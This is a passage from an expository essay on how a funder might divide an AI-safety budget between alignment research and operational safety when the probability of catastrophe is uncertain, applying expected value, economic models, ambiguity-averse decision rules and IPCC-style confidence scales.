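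The answer therefore depends on the top of the range, which the funder knows least about. Lowering the upper end from 2% to 1% cuts the log-uniform mean to 0.21% and moves the whole $100 million to operations. The allocation switches at an upper end of about 1.5%. No evidence on misalignment is precise enough to distinguish an upper end of 1% from one of 2%.

Diminishing returns make the result less abrupt. Suppose the harm averted on each side grows with the square root of the money spent there, so that quadrupling the spending doubles the benefit. Let A be alignment spending, O operational spending and θ = 1,000p. The funder then chooses A and O, which add up to $100 million, to make 3√O + θ√A as large as possible. At the best split the last dollar does equal good on both sides, so 3/√O = θ/√A. Solving for the alignment share gives

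A / (A + O) = θ² / (θ² + 9).

Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% reduces θ from 10 to 1 and alignment's share of the budget from 92% to 10%.

| Spread of p | Mean of p | Alignment budget, constant returns | Alignment budget, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.01% to 2% | 1.0% | $100 million | $92 million |
| Log-uniform, 0.01% to 2% | 0.38% | $100 million | $61 million |
| Log-uniform, 0.01% to 1% | 0.21% | $0 | $34 million |

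The formula also gives the value of p that a given split implies. Under square-root returns, a funder who gives alignment 20% of the budget acts as if p were 0.15%, and one who splits the money evenly acts as if p were 0.3%.

Diminishing returns also make mistakes less harmful. Suppose a funder uses the log-uniform spread up to 2% when the spread up to 1% is right. With constant returns, the funder puts everything into alignment and averts 28% less expected harm than the best choice would. With square-root returns, the loss is about 4%. The shape of the returns can therefore matter as much as p, and nobody has measured it for alignment research.

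### How much a whole economy should spend

The example takes the $100 million as given. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large such a budget should be for a whole country. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-off risk of extinction. The person keeps spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment today as it gains in the chance of living on. Rearranging that condition gives

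s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The elasticity η measures effectiveness: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of the person's remaining life, v, is in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so v is around 180. Jones illustrates the formula with what he considers low values, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

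0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

On those figures, it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. He compares this spending with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones's full model specifies how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, there is a single extinction risk, after ten years, with a probability of 1% if nobody acts. Half of that risk remains however much is spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, which Jones's slides give as a cut from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

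| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

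If spending is very effective, the best budget is slightly lower, because society solves more of the problem for less money. The baseline result is almost nine times the 1.8% illustration, mostly because the elasticity is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, compared with 0.01 in the illustration. Neither elasticity comes from data on what safety spending has achieved.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

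Zero can be the right answer even when the risk is real, because the first dollar may buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation this happens when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what society would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, W is a tenth as large, the product is 0.3, and the best spending is nothing.

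The 8.1% is an average of the budgets chosen across simulated runs. In each run, the society knows its own risk and how well spending works, and chooses the best budget for those values. A society that doesn't know which run it is in would generally have a different best budget. The example budget shows how large the difference can be. If simulated funders each knew their own p, drawn from the log-uniform spread up to 2%, 36% of them would spend everything on alignment and the rest would spend nothing on it, for an average of $36 million. With constant returns, a single funder who knew only the spread would maximise expected value by spending all $100 million on alignment.

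Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, hundreds of times what the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety may give in 2026. But this figure doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget, because Jones's model compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, so a dollar of safety spending has to avert only a dollar of harm. In the example, a dollar spent on alignment has to avert more than the $3 of harm that a dollar of operational work averts. If the example funder could raise more money at no extra cost, operational work would already be worth expanding, and alignment work would be too whenever p was above 0.1%. The model therefore supports increasing total safety spending more clearly than it supports moving money out of operational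 safety.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far larger numbers. They calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to be certain of a good outcome, in a world where advanced AI takes over the main decisions and the economy grows very fast. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would still give up at least 10% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. These figures are limits on what completely removing the risk could be worth, whereas Jones estimates how much to spend given that safety spending works imperfectly.

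Growiec and Prettner's results also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. They calculate the largest one-off risk of extinction that the planner would accept in return for economic growth of 30% a year. It is 0.28% in their preferred case, but 45% if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. They used the second assumption for the prices above because it makes the planner less cautious and so lowers the prices. People who disagree about the acceptable level of risk may therefore disagree about the value of wealth rather than about AI.

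The economist Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data, but doubted several of the inputs. It was fairly clear what the output lost in the pandemic achieved, but it is much less clear what a trillion dollars of AI safety spending would achieve. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the pace of AI development, so their cost includes any benefits of AI that are delayed or lost. Lashkari also noted that the expert surveys behind the probabilities might be biased, for example by overconfidence.

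### Harm without a ceiling

The example fixes the cost of a catastrophe at $10 trillion. If the cost has no known upper limit, the expected value may not be finite. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this, which he called the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

His argument starts from a quantity whose spread people can only estimate from a limited number of observations, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Because the true spread may be larger than the estimate, extreme outcomes are more likely than they would be under a bell curve of known width. Their probability falls only slowly as they get worse, which gives the distribution a "fat tail". The worse the outcome, the more a little extra consumption would be worth to the survivors, and this value rises faster than the probability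 falls. The amount of consumption that people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future therefore grows without limit. More observations improve the estimate of the middle of the distribution, but no finite number removes the fat tail.

The harm can be capped, because even the end of civilisation is a finite loss. Weitzman included such a cap himself, based on the value of civilisation. This removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) stressed that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars.

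Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe costing at least $10 trillion is 0.1%, and that each tenfold increase in that threshold cuts the probability to a tenth. Catastrophes costing between $10 trillion and $100 trillion then add about $23 billion a year to the expected cost, and each further tenfold band adds the same amount. In the example budget, alignment becomes the better buy when the expected cost passes $30 billion a year, so a funder who counts only the first band chooses operations, while one who counts the first two chooses alignment.

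William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that a fat tail produces this result only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. If catastrophes ten times as costly were a hundredth as likely, the first band in the invented example would add $18 billion and the second $1.8 billion. All the bands together would add no more than $20 billion, so it would hardly matter where the funder stopped counting.

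To judge how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe collapses were common, but the worst ones were too rare to satisfy the theorem unless people were more averse to risk than they normally appear to be. He also used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. These findings offer limited reassurance about AI, because no comparable record constrains estimates of the harm a misaligned system could do, and past economic collapses are the kind of ordinary experience that Weitzman thought could not reveal the far tail.

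Nordhaus's other reply, which is more useful to a funder, is that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be and includes no policies. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they would do should not affect spending on asteroid defence. An alignment funder likewise needs to know how much harm a grant would avert. If alignment research mainly prevents moderate catastrophes and could do little about the worst ones, the far tail should have little effect on the budget.

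### Estimates that are too good to be true

Expected-value comparisons also tend to favour options whose value has been overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average but has some random error. The project with the highest estimate is probably one the analyst overestimated. On average, its estimate will exceed its true value by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error (the standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors).

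This matters when a funder compares a precise estimate with a rough one. Estimates of the operational return are always close to $3 million. An alignment estimate might be $1 million or $20 million depending on who makes it, and the funder will move money to alignment mainly when the estimate is high.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it, and to pull rough estimates further. In the simplest case,

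revised estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance),

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety projects avert $2 million per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. An alignment estimate of $10 million has an error of about $6 million, so w is 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1, and the revised estimate is $2.8 million. An operational estimate of $3 million has an error of about $0.2 million and hardly changes. Operations now win narrowly, although the original alignment estimate was more than three times as high.

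The correction is only as reliable as the prior. If the standard deviation among safety projects were $4 million instead of $2 million, the revised alignment figure would be about $4.5 million, and alignment would again rank higher. A funder can learn the spread of returns among road-safety schemes from past schemes, but has no comparable set of alignment projects with known effects on the chance of catastrophe. Someone who expects a few projects to do enormous good should discount a high estimate less than the formula does.

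A funder can also make the correction twice. If its spread for p already accounts for how often alarming predictions have turned out wrong, discounting the result again for that reason would unfairly penalise alignment. The correction can also favour alignment, because an estimate below the prior mean should go up. Funders rarely notice those cases because they turn such projects down and never learn what the projects would have achieved.

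### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Valuing about 8 billion lives at the American figure of $10 million each puts the cost of extinction at $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. This lowers the break-even value of p to about one in 2.7 million a year. Any probability above zero justifies spending the whole budget on alignment if the stakes are large enough.

Many people think something has gone wrong by this point. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the utility functions that Weitzman used, without his cap, society should pay this no matter how small the chance of impact. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward in return for the victim's wallet. Even if the victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false,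 the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result then depends on how the funder groups decisions. At p = 1%, each $1 million of alignment spending lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and the full $100 million lowers it by one in 10,000. A funder who ignored anything below one in 100,000 would reject a hundred separate $1 million grants but would consider the same grants as a single programme.

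Another response is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Nordhaus suggests treating the collapse of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Caps have awkward consequences too, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose someone starts with a certain benefit and repeatedly exchanges it for one that is ten times as large but 0.1% less likely. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after 20,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Someone who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges, giving up a much larger prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Maximizing expected value without a cap means accepting the final gamble. All three positions are uncomfortable, so the paradox is a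 problem for the alternatives to expected value as well.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this by arguing that preventing catastrophes is worthwhile at ordinary probabilities and stakes. They count only American lives, using the values US agencies already use, and give no weight to distant generations. Using published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least 5 billion people in the next decade at about 1.85%. That gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying this way, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

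They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade. They judge that it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Their best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

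This answers the worry about tiny probabilities of catastrophe, since 1.85% is not tiny, and neither are most values in the example's range for p. It does less to address the small chance that a particular budget will prevent a catastrophe. If a road-safety programme saves 181,500 lives in expectation, it will almost certainly save roughly that many. Shulman and Thornley's package would have about one chance in 1,000 of saving more than 180 million Americans and would otherwise prevent no catastrophe on that scale. The two programmes are equal when judged by expected value. A funder who wants to be confident of achieving something would choose road safety, but one who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes has reason to choose the package, much as people buy fire insurance they will probably never use.

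The calculation also depends on the 0.1-point cut, which is the authors' judgement. At their stated cost and discount rate, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a modest error in that judgement could change the result. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, and the authors do not estimate separately what that money would achieve. Their case for the pandemic measures is better supported. Pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. Frequency data on smaller disasters can therefore justify the pandemic spending without an estimate of the chance of a larger one. Alignment funders cannot make the same calculation because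 they have no record of smaller misalignment disasters.

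## Replacing one probability with a set of probabilities

The expected-value method needs a single mean for p. In the example budget, cutting the top of the range from 2% to 1% moved the whole $100 million from alignment to operations. A funder who thinks the evidence can't support such a precise choice can instead use a *set of probabilities*, which contains all the probability assignments the evidence permits. In the example, the set contains every value of p from 0.01% to 2%.

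### What belongs in the set

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, explain the idea with a coin, following the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses can reasonably put the chance of heads on the next toss at one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin could give the same answer, but it would hide how little they know, whereas a set of probabilities running from 0 to 1 would show it.

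A funder who uses a set of probabilities takes no view on where in the range p lies, so there is no mean to calculate. This differs from holding a probability distribution over the range, even a uniform one.

Climate economists adopted these methods because their evidence is of this kind. In *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2014) plot twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The distributions disagree most about the chance of very high warming. Scientists cannot treat them as independent estimates, because the underlying models share features and data. Finding out which model is best would require a second Earth. In *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, Heal and Millner (2015) argue that the standard approach forces an analyst to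 merge such distributions into one and treat the result as if it came from a single well-tested model. Alignment funders have the same difficulty, and they have no counterpart to the temperature record to start from.

Someone still has to decide which probabilities to include in the set. Bradley and colleagues warn that a set containing every probability logically consistent with the evidence will usually be too wide to be useful. For example, a funder who included every published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would learn nothing from the resulting set. The usual advice is to include only values the decision-maker finds reasonable, but this brings back some of the judgement that the set was meant to avoid.

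New evidence does not necessarily narrow the set either. The funder can update each probability by Bayes' rule, but someone who is certain that p is 2% will still be certain after any number of years without a catastrophe. The set shrinks only if the funder drops values of p that would make the observed record too unlikely, and a few years without a catastrophe are not enough to rule out any value in the range.

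### Rules that only exclude

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a cautious rule, now called *maximality*, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A funder who follows it rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

In the example, moving $1 million from operations to alignment changes the expected harm averted by

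1,000 × p − 3 million dollars,

which is a loss of $2.9 million when p is 0.01% and a gain of $17 million when p is 2%. Because the sign changes within the range, no split is better than another under every p. Maximality therefore excludes nothing, and the funder may divide the money in any way at all.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, is stricter. An option survives only if it is best or tied for best under at least one probability in the set. At every probability except the break-even point of 0.3%, one of the pure budgets is best. At 0.3%, all splits tie. So every split survives here too, but the mixed ones survive only because the set includes 0.3%.

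The two rules can give different answers when the choices are limited. Suppose the funder can pick from only three plans: all alignment, all operations, and an even split that loses $1 million to extra administration. At p = 0.3%, the even split averts $297 million of harm and each of the others averts $300 million. At every other value of p, at least one of the other plans also averts more harm than the even split. Levi's rule rejects the even split because it is never best. Walley's rule keeps it because neither of the other plans beats it at every value of p: it does better than the all-operations plan when p is high and better than the all-alignment plan when p is low. A funder who values hedging will probably find Walley's rule more sensible here, though Levi would reply that no view of the evidence makes the even split the right choice.

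Diminishing returns narrow the choice only slightly. With the square-root returns used earlier, the best alignment budget is about $0.1 million when p is 0.01% and about $98 million when p is 2%. Both rules exclude only splits that put the alignment budget outside this range.

### Choosing by the worst case

To get a definite answer, the funder needs a rule that ranks the surviving options. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler adapted it to sets of probabilities in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). For each option f, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility under every probability in the set C and keeps the lowest:

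V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of EU_p(f).

Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest V. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived expected utility, but they weakened his sure-thing principle enough to allow the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's urn problems.

The result in the example depends on whether the funder counts the total loss that remains after the money is spent or the harm that the money averts. Suppose we add to the invented figures that operational failures cause $300 million of harm a year, and that the full $100 million could prevent all of it.

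| Budget | Loss remaining, p = 0.01% | Loss remaining, p = 2% | Harm averted, p = 0.01% | Harm averted, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | $1.00 billion | $200.0 billion | $0.30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| All alignment | $1.29 billion | $198.3 billion | $0.01 billion | $2.00 billion |

For remaining loss, the worst case is always p = 2%. At that probability, spending the whole budget on alignment leaves a loss of $198.3 billion and spending it all on operations leaves $200 billion, so maximin selects alignment. For harm averted, the worst case for alignment is p = 0.01%, where alignment spending averts almost no harm, so maximin selects operations. Mixed budgets fall between these two options in both calculations, so maximin never selects them.

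An expected-value funder would not have this problem. The harm averted is the loss with no spending minus the loss that remains. For any given p, the loss with no spending is the same for every budget, so this funder ranks budgets the same way whether they use harm averted or remaining loss. But the loss with no spending is $1.3 billion when p is 0.01% and $200.3 billion when p is 2%, so switching between the two measures changes which p counts as the worst.

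Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies to outcomes, and the outcome that affects people is the loss that remains, which is a good reason to prefer the first calculation. Funders will often end up using the second, though, because trustees and auditors ask what a grant achieved. An organisation that fears it has wasted its money may believe it is being cautious while doing nothing about the larger danger.

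Maximin also ignores almost everything in the set. With constant returns, its answer for remaining loss would be the same whether the top of the range were 0.4% or 20%, even if nearly all the evidence pointed to the bottom. In a climate example described by Heal and Millner, Woodward and Bishop applied maximin to Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They allowed two scenarios, one catastrophic and one ordinary, and let policymakers change course in 2085. The best policy under maximin was to act as if the catastrophic scenario were true until then.

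A common way to soften this is to take a weighted mix of each option's worst and best cases:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

The weight α expresses the funder's pessimism, and α = 1 gives maximin again. Applying the rule to remaining loss in the example is the same as choosing one probability, α × 2% + (1 − α) × 0.01%, and maximising expected value. The funder then chooses alignment if α is above about 15%. If the funder applies the rule to harm averted instead, it chooses alignment if α is below about 85%. A moderately cautious funder, with α between these two values, would therefore choose alignment under either measure. This agreement holds only if the effect of alignment spending is known.

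### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

Now suppose the funder knows that p is 1% but does not know what alignment spending achieves. Each $1 million might lower p by one ten-thousandth of its value, as before, or it might do nothing. In the worst case it does nothing, while $1 million of operational spending still averts $3 million of harm. Under maximin, the funder therefore puts everything into operations. This time the choice is the same whether the funder counts total losses or losses averted, because the loss without any spending is $100 billion even if the research works.

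So two equally cautious funders using the same rule can reach opposite answers because they are unsure about different things. If p and the remedy's effect are both unknown, and the effect may be zero, maximin again favours operations. Maximin applied to remaining loss would favour alignment instead if the funder could show that the research had at least 15% of its assumed effect, since at p = 2% that would avert $3 million per million dollars spent. Establishing such a minimum effect would help this funder more than a better estimate of p.

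The weighted mix performs badly when both p and the effectiveness of the research are unknown. Remaining loss is greatest when p is high and the research is useless, and smallest when p is low and the research is effective. Operations spending does better in both cases, so it ranks first at every value of α. Yet alignment spending would do by far the most good if p were high and the research worked, averting $20 million in losses per million dollars spent. The rule gives that possibility no weight because it is neither the best case nor the worst.

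The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, avoids this by counting every member of the set. The decision-maker gives each probability assignment a weight w, calculates the option's expected utility under it, and passes that figure through a curve φ before averaging:

V(f) = w₁ × φ(EU₁) + w₂ × φ(EU₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ bends downwards, a bad expected result under one assignment counts for more than an equally large good result under another. As the bend becomes extreme, the model approaches maximin.

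Suppose the funder gives equal weight to p = 0.05% and p = 0.45%, knows that alignment spending works as originally assumed, and penalises the square of the remaining loss.

| Budget | Loss if p = 0.05% | Loss if p = 0.45% | Average loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | $5.00 billion | $45.00 billion | $25.00 billion | 1,025.0 |
| All alignment | $5.25 billion | $44.85 billion | $25.05 billion | 1,019.5 |

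The mean of p is 0.25%, below the break-even point, so operations have the lower average loss. Alignment has the lower average squared loss because it helps most when the loss is greatest. Here the funder's aversion to ambiguity changes the decision even though its beliefs stay the same.

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) used this model in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* to study cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They found that greater aversion to ambiguity can raise or lower the best level of cuts. An ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to the scientific models under which people end up worst off. If emission cuts also do the most good under those models, the planner should cut more, and otherwise less. When Millner and colleagues added uncertainty about climate sensitivity to a standard climate-economy model, the value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, and in some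 plausible cases it rose greatly.

The same reasoning explains the result for alignment. If p is uncertain, the bad cases are those with a high p, where alignment money does the most good. But if the uncertainty is about how well the remedy works, the bad cases are those where the money does nothing.

Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang have since estimated both effects in one climate model, according to KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025). Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% compared with business as usual.

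| What the planner is averse to doubt about | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% |
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 56.93% |
| How much economic damage warming does | 54.11% |
| How cost-effective the cuts are | 48.79% |

These changes are modest, partly because the planner already had good reason to cut emissions by about half. The effects can add up or cancel out, and a planner who believes that others have exaggerated the danger may cut far less or not at all. The case for cuts also depends on how much warming would cost society and how much research could achieve. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) ties the timing of a cautious response to both.

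Private investors mostly face doubt of the second kind, since they care about what their own money earns. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that under fairly general conditions ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. Investors would reject some projects as ambiguous that they would accept as ordinary risks, but never the reverse. An alignment funder who thinks like an investor will tend to do the same.

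"Be cautious under uncertainty" is therefore incomplete advice for a safety budget. A cautious funder who accounts for how little anyone knows about the effect of alignment spending will often put less money into alignment as a result.

### Letting the stakes choose the set

Most of these rules use the same set of probabilities for every decision, which seems wrong. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town, with a small and uncertain chance of disaster, to boarding a bus without a ticket, with a small and uncertain chance of a fine. If the disaster is 100,000 times worse than the fine and the plant's benefits are 100,000 times greater than the free ride's, expected value and maximin each give the same answer in both cases. But many people would want better evidence before building the plant than before boarding the bus.

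In *Confidence and Decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill lets the stakes determine which set of probabilities a decision-maker uses. The sets are nested. The smallest contains the best estimates, but the decision-maker has little confidence that it includes the truth. The decision-maker has more confidence in larger sets because they rule out less. Higher stakes require more confidence, and therefore a larger set. A "cautiousness coefficient" specifies how much confidence a person or organisation demands at each level of stakes. The decision-maker then applies maximin or another rule to the chosen set.

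Suppose the funder's best estimate of p is 0.6%. It has medium confidence that p lies between 0.4% and 1%, but high confidence only that p lies between 0.01% and 2%. Every value from 0.4% to 1% is above the break-even point, so if the decision needs only medium confidence, the funder can choose alignment without any further rule. If the decision needs high confidence, the funder has to use the wider range, which includes values at which operations is the better choice, and must again choose between maximin and its rivals.

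The choice then depends on how the funder measures stakes, which Hill's approach leaves open. If the stakes are the worst possible outcome, they are $10 trillion for even the smallest grant, and every decision needs the wide set. If they are the most that the decision could change, they are at most $17 million for a $1 million grant and up to $1.7 billion for the whole budget. The second measure seems more sensible, but it lets the funder change the answer by splitting up the money. A hundred $1 million grants might all go to alignment on medium confidence, while a single $100 million decision would need the wide set and could go to operations. The funder can avoid this by setting the stakes for the year's programme as a whole.

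### Confidence in climate reports and insurance prices

Hill's approach suits the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. These reports use two scales. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very unlikely" means 0–10%, and "extremely unlikely" means 0–5%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much evidence supports a finding and how consistent that evidence is. The IPCC's fifth assessment report stated with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C. It stated with only medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to be above 6°C.

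Ordinary expected value calculations cannot use the confidence ratings. The smooth ambiguity model can, but it needs numerical weights, and the IPCC only ranks its confidence levels. Hill's approach needs only the ranking. Bradley and colleagues illustrate it with a set of distributions consistent with the published findings, in which the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is at most 10% with medium confidence and at most 20% with high confidence. They recommend that the IPCC report some findings at more than one confidence level, so that readers with more at stake can use the wider range. Scientists would supply the nested sets of distributions, and the public and its representatives would decide how much confidence a decision requires.

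*Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) gives a good example of what the likelihood scale leaves out. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013. The research behind that range grew enormously over those years, but only a confidence rating could show the change.

AI developers could adopt a similar pair of defined scales, which would give Anthropic's "low" rating a numerical meaning and show how much evidence supports it. But the IPCC's own phrases would be too coarse. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, which includes the example's break-even point of 0.3%. A developer would have to report numerical ranges at the bottom of the scale.

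The proposal has been challenged in its own field, climate science. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a comment on the 2018 version, questions what the distributions in the nested sets mean. It considers two main answers. If they describe objective chances, they misrepresent climate science, because the published distributions mostly express incomplete knowledge, not physical randomness. If they describe degrees of belief, each should take all the evidence into account, but most published distributions rest on one kind of evidence, such as ancient climates or the modern temperature record. Very few studies combine every kind, and nobody has a principled way to rank the results by confidence. Sorting partial estimates into sets would therefore produce numbers with no clear meaning.

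Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that the comment rests on two misunderstandings. They defend giving a wider range to gain confidence, and attribute the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. They also deny having committed to one procedure for producing the confidence ratings, and add that the IPCC's sixth assessment used a version of that procedure.

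The reply shows that the proposal is more workable than the comment suggests, but how to rank the estimates matters a great deal for AI. Experts' probabilities of catastrophe avoid part of the objection, since each is supposed to be someone's overall belief rather than an estimate based on one kind of evidence. But a funder who gives medium confidence to 0.4%–1% has no agreed scale to justify choosing that range over 0.1%–1%, which would no longer settle the decision.

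Other climate researchers would keep poorly understood possibilities out of decisions. In a dispute over projections of sea-level rise, *Responses to Community Comments* accepts that planners should consider unlikely processes if science supports the estimate of their likelihood, but objects to including processes that scientists understand too poorly to project reliably. This policy protects coastal towns from spending heavily on a claim that later proves wrong. Applied to AI, it would probably exclude misalignment catastrophe until the science improved, so a funder who worries about acting too late has good reason to reject it.

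Insurance provides a smaller-scale example of the confidence approach. In *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg describe how an insurer's scientists asked philosophers for help with pricing hurricane insurance. The official record for the US Atlantic coast contains only about 300 storms that made landfall, roughly a third of them major hurricanes, so insurers rely on simulation models. These models give conflicting results, and a Florida regulator once collected 972 of them. A leading modelling firm combines thirteen into a weighted average, which hides the conflict from the people who set prices. Some insurers respond by raising the average, but they have no principled way to decide by how much.

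Roussos and colleagues consider a hypothetical contract that pays £100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in 2025. The insurer must charge enough to cover the expected payout plus £5,000 for the cost of holding capital. Ten models give probabilities of a hit between 0.61% and 0.92%.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | £5,720 |
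| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | £6,440 |
| Confidence approach, medium confidence (0.68%–0.76%) | 0.76% | £5,760 |
| Confidence approach, high confidence (0.61%–0.91%) | 0.91% | £5,910 |

The insurer in the example considers the stakes fairly high but demands high confidence only for even more important decisions, so it charges £5,760. The last row shows what a more cautious insurer would charge. The confidence approach costs the customer much less than doubling the average, and the insurer can explain where the extra £40 comes from.

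The method works well for hurricanes because the models differ by a factor of only about 1.5, so changing the set of probabilities moves the price by a few per cent. In the example budget, the highest value of p is 200 times the lowest, so changing the set can reverse the decision. The procedure still shows the funder's reasoning, but it can't make up for the missing evidence.

### Refusing two good offers

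The best-known objection to replacing a single probability with a set comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Elga imagines two bets on the same event, offered one right after the other. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The other wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose set of probabilities for the event runs from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet, because each has a negative expected value under some probability in the set.

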